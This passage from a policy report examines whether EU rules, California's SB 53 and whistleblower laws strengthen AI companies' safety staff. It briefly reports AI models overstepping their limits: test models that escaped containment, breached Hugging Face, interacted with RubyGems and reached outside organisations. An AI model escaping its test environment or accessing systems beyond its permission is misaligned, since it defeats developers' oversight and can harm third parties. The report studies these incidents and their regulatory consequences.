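OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, but it isn't clear that either follows this arrangement. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. If she also monitors systemic risk, she holds two jobs that the code's model arrangement separates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, which raises the same difficulty. Neither company is necessarily breaking its promise, because the code lets companies divide the jobs in other ways that suit their structure, and another executive may do the monitoring. But signing the code evidently didn't stop OpenAI from putting safety under a research leader.

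The second part of the clause requires boards and executives to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. OpenAI executives routinely turned down requests for chips from the company's Superalignment researchers. This rule might not have helped those researchers much, because the resources must be "appropriate" for the risks but there is no minimum, so an executive could refuse a request by saying that the team already had enough. Researchers who study how to control models that don't exist yet also might not count as responsible for a current model's risks.

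The third part requires a company to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one. These include staff who can challenge decisions about risk, are independent enough to assess a model without bias, and say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another sign is that managers act on internal reports.

Protection from retaliation appears only in this list. It would bar a company from dismissing, demoting, taking legal action against or negatively evaluating an employee for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that the employee reasonably believes to be true. However, the list's examples are joined by "and/or", so a company could point to its surveys and reporting channels instead. The March 2025 draft had made non-retaliation a separate commitment. The protection in the final version is much weaker, and employees who need firm protection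 have to rely on whistleblower law.

Two other commitments may give safety staff more leverage than the clause about them. A signatory must base its decision to develop or release a model on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, though it sets its own criteria for acceptability. It must also record the key decisions in its risk assessments and, on request, show those records to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An executive who overrules a tester might have to explain the decision to a regulator months later. The public would not see the records, so outsiders still couldn't tell how often executives overruled testers.

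### What a signature is worth as evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before they could sign the code. Their signatures may show only that the code asked for much of what they had already written down. Anthropic also had a risk officer before the code existed. Stelling and colleagues looked for such an officer in other companies' frameworks and found only brief mentions of a similar role, at G42, Cohere and Microsoft. They did not credit OpenAI, Google or xAI with one, although all three had signed the safety chapter or were about to. Some of the frameworks were older than the code, so these findings are better evidence of what companies had when they signed than of what they did afterwards.

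Legal caution explains the signatures at least as well as the influence of safety teams does. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), so a company's lawyers would recommend signing even if its safety team had no influence.

Signing can also be an easy way to look responsible. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can sign the safety chapter even if it has no systemic-risk models and no plans to build one. A company that does build them can start from a template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the code. It includes a section on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. The template helps a company that wants to do the work properly, but it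 also makes the document easy to produce.

On the other hand, signing had some drawbacks. Four American companies signed during the federal retreat from regulation, although the Trump administration criticised the Commission's approval of the code. They also gave the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check. A company that intended to ignore its safety staff might have preferred to refuse, as Meta did.

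Judging by the Future of Life Institute's grades, signing was a weak indication of how seriously a company took safety. The three American companies with the best grades had all signed, but xAI, which signed the chapter on safety, scored lower than Meta, which refused to sign.

### What changed inside the companies

AI Frontiers predicted that the code would probably make frontier companies' practices safer. So far, the clearest change is in the companies' documents. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy the code. This meant more work for the people who wrote it, but probably didn't give them more authority, if critics are right that the document leaves out part of the Safety Advisory Group's role.

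In September 2025, a month after the European duties began, Google added two risks to its framework, manipulation and loss of control. Both fit the systemic risks that the Act's enforcers care about. The timing suggests that the Act may have influenced Google, but Google may have added the risks because of its own research. Neither addition settled who could stop a release.

No public evidence shows that the code led to a hire, promotion or new reporting line at any frontier company, so the claim that it raised safety staff's standing lacks a public example. Such changes may still have happened. Companies seldom cite a regulation when they explain an appointment, and a company could easily have created a monitoring role and described it only in documents for the AI Office.

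### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, get access to models and restrict or recall them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If frequent inspection makes companies keep their promises, as Short and Toffel's study of polluting facilities suggests, 36 people is a small team for the job.

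The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. Technical staff would have to help answer questions on all three. But the reported topics didn't include how responsibility is divided inside a company, so the clause that matters most to safety staff doesn't seem to have been an early priority.

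OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced questions about two accidents, the Hugging Face break-in and tests in which an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel about losses of control. The Commission lists Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, among the panel's 60 members, so at least one former safety employee now advises a regulator with power over his old company.

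On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies are full signatories of the code. The investigations may have been planned partly because both companies disclosed their accidents. However, Soares notes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI had signed up to the code's reporting deadlines nine months earlier.

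### The research exemption

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. It does cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) points out that nobody is sure how to classify a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment and didn't. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

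The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with its large pre-training run. Bloomberg's sources similarly thought the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports this reading, because signatories promise to track serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

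Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. On that view, a model that never left the laboratory fits the Act awkwardly, even if it affected other people's computers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar incidents in future might not be covered.

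The Commission's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about losing control of models, while Gori's concern fits the law's structure better. A court may eventually have to choose between them. The answer matters a lot to safety staff, because both companies' breaches last summer began with experiments. If the exemption covers internal tests, safety staff can cite European law to oppose a launch, but not to oppose an experiment with a model that might break out.

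## Did policy and compliance staff strengthen safety researchers or displace them?

Laws like SB 53 and the EU AI Act create work for both technical researchers, who test the models, and compliance staff, who turn the results into system cards, incident reports and answers to regulators. Researchers may gain influence because the company needs their results, or lose it to the compliance staff who handle the documents. The evidence suggests that compliance staff displaced researchers at Google and, on some subjects, at OpenAI, and weakly suggests that they strengthened researchers at Anthropic. This evidence is more about publishing and reporting lines than about money.

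### From a test result to a legal filing

If testers find that a new model gives a novice some help with making a biological weapon, they write up the experiment and say how confident they are. A body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Other staff reduce the finding to a few paragraphs for the system card, and lawyers check them against the company's framework and the law. If something goes wrong after release, compliance staff have to decide whether it counts as a critical safety incident that the company must report.

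SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lawyer who approves the sentence "the model gives novices no significant help" needs a tester who will vouch for it. A tester who had only three days with the model can refuse, which gives the lawyer a reason to support a longer test. But the lawyer can also make the sentence vaguer, which takes minutes and avoids the delay.

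Internal auditors have a scheme for dividing this kind of work, which their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, calls the Three Lines Model. Applied to an AI company, it looks roughly like this:

| Line | Job | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build the product and manage the risks that it creates | Research and product teams, including alignment researchers who help to train the model |
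| Second | Advise the builders, monitor them and challenge their decisions | Dangerous-capability testers, compliance staff, a risk officer |
| Third | Tell the board whether the other two lines are working | Internal auditors |

The EU code's clause on responsibility is much the same as the three lines model. Testers are the hardest group to place, because they belong to the second line only if they can challenge the builders, who are the first. OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to the first line when it put them under a research leader in July 2026. Lobbyists aren't in the model, since their job is to influence the government's rules rather than the company's risks.

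Internal audit, the third line, matters for researchers because an auditor could compare a tester's original report with the published system card and notice omissions. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got no credit for internal audit. At a company without auditors, the people who write the public documents have a lot of freedom in how they describe the tests.

### Two accounts of the same work

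On the optimistic account, legal duties give researchers a deadline, access to the model and a record of their warnings, which they would otherwise have to ask for. When a company must publish a report at release, product managers can't ignore the deadline, and researchers need access to the model before then. A record of warnings, like the one the EU code requires, makes researchers harder to overrule.

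On the pessimistic account, the same duties weaken safety researchers. Executives have limited time and may spend it with staff who can tell them what a senator wants or how to word an incident report. Anything a researcher writes can later reach a regulator or a court, so lawyers have a reason to discourage frank memos. Lobbyists have a reason to discourage papers that an opponent could quote. A company could then become very good at compliance, in the symbolic sense that Edelman described, while its researchers learned and reported less.

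Policy and compliance staff could strengthen some researchers while displacing others at the same company. For example, a biosecurity tester whose results go into a legal filing may gain influence, while an economist can't publish a paper about job losses.

### Lobbying and headcounts

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI disclosed $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, and Anthropic disclosed $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. For 2025 each disclosed about $3 million. Meta disclosed about $19 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024, but those totals include lobbying on privacy, competition and children's safety, and the filings don't show how much went to AI. The filings also generally exclude lobbying of state governments, and they exclude donations to political groups such as Leading the Future.

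Demand for lobbyists evidently did not fall in 2025, even though a strict federal law became less likely. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose by about 70% that year, and Anthropic's more than quadrupled. The companies still had plenty to lobby about, including state laws, chips and energy. If safety researchers lost influence that year because executives no longer worried about Washington, lobbyists should have lost influence too.

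These sums are also too small to have crowded out research. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending for 2025 was only about five times the salary it offered its new head of preparedness. Superalignment researchers said they lacked computing power, which lobbyists don't need. The two groups more plausibly competed for executives' attention, but nobody publishes figures for that.

OpenAI's headcounts are more consistent with displacement. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that the company's global affairs team, which deals with governments, had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35, and that OpenAI wanted 50 by the end of the year. By August 2024, the company's AGI safety staff had nearly halved, by Kokotajlo's count.

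| Group | People | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, global affairs | 3, then 35 | Early 2023, June 2024 | Financial Times |
| OpenAI, AGI safety | About 30, then about 16 | Before the 2024 departures, August 2024 | Kokotajlo |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 | May 2024 | Press reports |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 7 | February 2026 | Platformer |
| Google, responsible AI staff moving to global affairs | About 90 | August 2026 | DIGITIMES |

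This comparison supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI had almost no policy staff when ChatGPT made it famous, and any company in that position would have hired some. The two counts also come from different kinds of evidence, since one is a former employee's recollection and the other is a newspaper's report of a company's hiring plans. No frontier company publishes yearly counts of its policy staff and safety researchers using consistent definitions. Job advertisements can't replace those counts because they show only that a company wanted to hire.

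### What the publication record can show

Published research is the one measure that outsiders can count themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the papers that a language model classified as safety and reliability research, 383 had an author at one of the companies. When each institution is credited only for its share of a paper's authors, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

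Strauss and colleagues' company totals cover all generative-AI research: 969 papers from Google DeepMind, 369 from Microsoft, 64 each from OpenAI and Meta, and 62 from Anthropic. Meta's figure is probably too low, because the researchers didn't manually collect papers from its website. Publication seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024 across the companies and universities, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the drop at DeepMind, neither of which has much to do with compliance staff. They cite a report that DeepMind might be holding research back for competitive reasons, and they think its shift from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed.

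The data also exclude system cards, which combine research and compliance work. If a company's testers spent 2024 writing longer system cards and fewer papers, the count would fall even though they had done just as much testing. This seriously limits what the data can show about whether compliance displaced research. The series also ends before SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

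The subjects of the papers give a rough test of whether lobbyists filter what companies publish. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to publicise findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. A keyword search found 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from the universities, which looks like avoidance because the universities published only about 2.3 times as many papers overall. On accuracy, which includes the embarrassing problem of models making things up, the companies published 24 papers and the universities 28, so the companies published more than their overall output would predict. A company trying to hide its products' faults would presumably have avoided both subjects. Customers also pay for accuracy, so commercial interest explains this pattern at least as well as filtering by lobbyists does.

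### Complaints about publishing at OpenAI

Kokotajlo made the most direct accusation of displacement when he complained about lobbyists' influence over papers on AGI. Brundage found the limits too tight but did not blame lobbyists for them. He also wrote in his resignation statement that working inside OpenAI had biased his research, according to Business Insider, which got no reply from the company. This bias differs from censorship because a researcher who likes his colleagues and owns shares in the company may soften a conclusion before anybody asks him to.

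OpenAI offered to support Brundage's work after he left, and Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported little sign of animosity. A company determined to suppress his research would probably not have made that offer, although accepting it might have reduced some of the independence he sought by leaving.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that an OpenAI economist had left after complaining to colleagues that research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI replied that its economics team did rigorous analysis and that the company had widened the scope of its economic research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was the one putting AI into the world.

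Kwon's point is reasonable for a company, but it doesn't help a researcher whose finding has no solution yet. If AI is going to eliminate many jobs, the public would want to know before OpenAI has worked out what to do about it. Still, these economists studied how AI affects work, and the company's lobbyists have an obvious interest in what that research finds. The economists' experience is decent evidence that advocacy shaped economic research at OpenAI, but weak evidence about the people who test models for dangerous abilities. The company has continued to publish those testers' findings even when they were unflattering.

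### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and, in three and a half years at the company, was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If legal duties to publish strengthened anyone at OpenAI, he should have been among the first to benefit, but on 3 October 2026 he announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had quit.

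Robinson's complaint was about how OpenAI worked. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but that the stakes of the inevitable errors were growing with the technology's abilities. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during tests. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company was rushing between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

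Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

He cared more about culture than about any single safeguard because cultural problems can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous failure in ten. If their misses are independent, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But if the usual reason for a miss is that everybody is rushing to meet the same launch date, all three will tend to miss the same failures, and the figure could be close to one in ten. A system card could describe each safeguard accurately without disclosing this shared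 weakness.

Robinson also argued that rules and new laws would not be enough, and that controlling autonomous AI would need a new science. This counts against the simplest optimistic account, in which a duty to report makes a company careful, but not against regulation in general. American nuclear plants developed their culture of care under much heavier regulation than any AI company faces. They operate under federal licences, with government inspectors permanently on site, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 their operators also set up an institute to inspect one another.

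OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving the live monitoring of its models, and making sure that they did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin noted that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence that OpenAI does not simply ignore its testers. But Robinson was criticising a habit of launching first and fixing problems later, and one shelved launch can't show that the habit has ended.

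His account suggests that launches took priority over both careful testing and careful reporting. He did not say that lawyers or lobbyists had taken anything from researchers, and if launches did come first, the two groups had more reason to work together than to compete.

### Which account fits which company

The evidence from OpenAI is consistent with policy and compliance staff displacing the economists and, if Kokotajlo is right, the people writing about AGI. The evidence on testers is mixed. Legal duties gave the company more reason to keep them, but they already had less time for testing by May 2024, and the person who oversaw publication of their results left because he thought the company was moving too fast.

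Google is the clearest case of formal displacement, because it moved responsible-AI staff into the same organisation as its lobbyists. Whether those staff lost influence depends on how the company treats their findings when they conflict with its position on a bill. Google DeepMind began publishing less before the move, probably for commercial reasons.

Anthropic's policy staff have used their safety researchers' work more openly than policy staff at the other companies have. The company's March 2025 submission to the White House relied on the researchers' test results, so their findings shaped its lobbying. Anthropic's lobbying spending grew faster than OpenAI's that year, and none of its researchers publicly complained that policy staff were blocking their papers. This is weak evidence that policy staff strengthened the researchers, since unhappy researchers may have kept quiet, and Anthropic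 dropped its commitment to pause less than a year after the submission.

At Meta, job cuts and automation displaced the compliance staff themselves, so neither account fits well. At xAI, the safety team was so small by early 2026 that few researchers were left to strengthen or displace.

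## Do whistleblower laws give safety staff leverage?

Whistleblower laws make it less risky for safety researchers to take a warning outside the company when their managers ignore it, which should give managers a reason to listen. So far this leverage is probably small. California's SB 53 protects a narrow range of reports to a short list of recipients, Congress has not yet passed a broader federal bill, and no public lawsuit appears to have tested SB 53's protections.

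### Dangers that break no law

Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid them to punish employees for certain reports, usually of legal violations. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects reports of this kind. New York also protects people who report a serious danger to the public. Federal law does the same for government employees, but not for most private-sector employees.

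This leaves out much of what worries safety researchers. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the legal research institute LawAI, imagine a company whose tests show that users could get its new model to carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee confidentially reports this to a government agency and loses their job. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have had any legal recourse in 2025, because it was far from clear that the company had broken a law.

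### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements or lose equity they had already earned. The agreements barred them from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

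The equity that former staff held gave OpenAI unusual power over them. Employees of a listed company can sell vested shares on the stock market, but employees of a private company often have to wait for the company to organise a sale. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this lets AI companies pressure people long after they leave.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI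 researchers slam company on safety* printed the letter in full. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule prohibits agreements that stop people from reporting to the agency, and a company can break the rule without enforcing the agreement. One company paid an $18 million penalty under this rule in the 2024 fiscal year.

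A group of senators also noticed that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide whistleblower channels. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, they asked whether the company did the same itself.

All this happened while SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. If the threat of regulation had given safety staff much influence, fewer of them would probably have needed a public letter to ask for permission to speak. OpenAI dropped its exit terms because of bad publicity, at a time when the law offered its employees little protection.

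### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 extended California's protections to some dangers that break no law. These added protections apply only to "covered employees", whom the law defines as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

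The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. Early drafts included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law also applies only to developers of the largest models. In late January 2026, LawAI counted two companies publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers at other companies would first have had to work out whether the law applied to their employer.

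The danger must be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

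- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This clause therefore does not protect a tester who expects 40 deaths, one who expects a model's bad medical advice to kill hundreds of people one at a time, or one who thinks that criminals will direct the model to attack a power grid. Researchers seldom know how many people a new ability might harm, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage them from reporting anything.

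The threshold also excludes many ordinary disputes about safety. In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophe.

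Safety staff may find the protection for reporting violations more useful. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, and SB 53 created new violations for large developers, such as breaking their own safety frameworks or making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test before each launch and managers skip it, a tester can report that without having to show that anyone would have died.

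Bullock and Arnold put the damage from the cyberattacks in their example at tens of millions of dollars, far too little to count as a catastrophic risk. The employee could still report that the company had lied about following its framework. But if a framework says only that the company "may consider" a test, staff have nothing to report when the company skips it, so the law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

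### Where a warning can go, and what happens next

A covered employee can take a warning to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI notes that the term may exclude members of Congress. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

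Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors quarterly. Officers and directors accused in a report don't receive it. This could help a researcher whose manager would otherwise keep a warning from the board. But few people work on any particular danger, so the company may guess who wrote the report, and nothing explicitly bars it from trying to find out.

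If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI calls meagre for companies this large.

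### The federal bill

Republican U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model could escape its test environment, as it later did when it broke into Hugging Face. Current law might not protect that employee for warning the government, but the bill probably would.

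The bill also covers security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said he had received a formal warning for giving the board a memo about such gaps. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has denied that concerns he raised internally led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, the bill would have given him a good case, whereas under SB 53 he would have had to connect the memo to a catastrophe or a violation of the law.

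A whistleblower would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful one would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. But the bill doesn't mention equity. Someone who lost $300,000 in salary would get $600,000 for it, which is much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. The courts would have to decide whether the other remedies covered the rest.

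The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to *S. 1792* on the bill tracker LegisLetter. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to start again.

Whistleblower protections may matter more in the next Congress, because Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley's bill would explicitly protect employees who testify or otherwise help such an investigation.

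The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the Dodd-Frank Act can already protect AI employees who report that their company has violated securities law, for example when seeking investors. The SEC also pays whistleblowers rewards, which totaled more than $2.2 billion from 2012 to mid-2025. As Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to go public, a false claim about safety could become a securities violation, and a researcher who knew it was false could report it.

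### The European route

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the protection for relatives particularly relevant in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

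The directive can also protect someone who goes public if an earlier report to the authorities led to no appropriate action within a few months, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously and exchanging messages with officials.

A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the EU whistleblower directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it probably wouldn't stop an American employer from firing that researcher. It would be much more useful to staff in a company's Paris or Dublin office.

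| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees for catastrophic risks; any employee for violations | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, applicants, shareholders and others with a work connection |
| What they can report | Danger to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage; violations of the law | Substantial and specific dangers; violations of federal law; security gaps | Breaches of the AI Act |
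| Who can receive it | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; sometimes the public |
| What happens after retaliation | Lawsuit, temporary court order, legal fees | Job back, double lost pay, compensation | Remedies vary by country; the employer must justify its action |
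| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not passed by mid-2026 | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |

### How an unused right can change a decision

Whistleblower protection could increase safety staff's influence even if nobody ever contacts the attorney general:

1. A tester warns a manager in writing that a safeguard doesn't work.
2. The manager knows that the tester can report the problem outside the company, and that punishing the tester could lead to a lawsuit.
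3. Ignoring the warning now carries a bigger risk of an investigation, in which the written warning would be evidence.
4. The manager fixes the safeguard because that has become cheaper than ignoring the tester.

Suppose the repair would cost $3 million and an outside report would cost the company $50 million in legal fees and lost customers. If a tester without protection has a 2% chance of reporting, ignoring the warning costs $1 million on average, so the manager ignores it. If protection raises the chance to 10%, the average cost rises to $5 million, so the manager approves the repair.

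This example depends heavily on the invented $50 million. If the only cost were a $1 million fine under SB 53, a 10% chance of a report would add at most $100,000 to the expected cost of ignoring the warning, and the manager would still ignore it. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law. A confidential report may not produce publicity either. Staff therefore have the most leverage when their warning concerns a broken legal promise and officials are already investigating the company.

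Managers could also respond by telling safety staff less. A tester who never sees the result of an experiment can't report it, so a badly designed law might reduce researchers' access to information. But LawAI notes that a company that has already reported an incident to the state has a reason to tell its employees, because otherwise one of them might report the company for hiding it.

The best evidence of leverage would be records from the internal channels, particularly if they showed warnings, the company's responses and any change to a launch. Researchers could also compare covered employees with contractors, who gained no new protection under SB 53. If managers began acting on more of the employees' warnings after January 2026 but not on more of the contractors', the law would be a likely reason. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly totals of the whistleblower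 reports the office has reviewed, but these won't show what happened inside each company.

The apparent lack of lawsuits is weak evidence about whether whistleblower laws give safety staff leverage. Companies may be listening to their staff, or staff may be too afraid or too unsure of the law to use it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The company did not say what the information was, but Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned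 the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. In an open letter published on 8 October, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

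The three fired safety researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. In their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, they warned that the company's communications about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

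The public evidence doesn't show what the three researchers shared or what OpenAI had authorised them to share, so outsiders can't tell whether they leaked information, misunderstood the rules or faced retaliation. All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in September, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated those posts for about three weeks, which fits its claim that it did not fire the researchers for speaking out. But a company that tolerates critical posts may still object when an employee gives embarrassing details to an outside investigator.

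SB 53 almost certainly wouldn't protect the alleged disclosure to METR, whatever the information was, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI's management. At least two of the three employees worked on safety, so the law may well have covered them, but it is unknown whether the information revealed a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Bullock said in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. Grassley's bill wouldn't protect such disclosures either.

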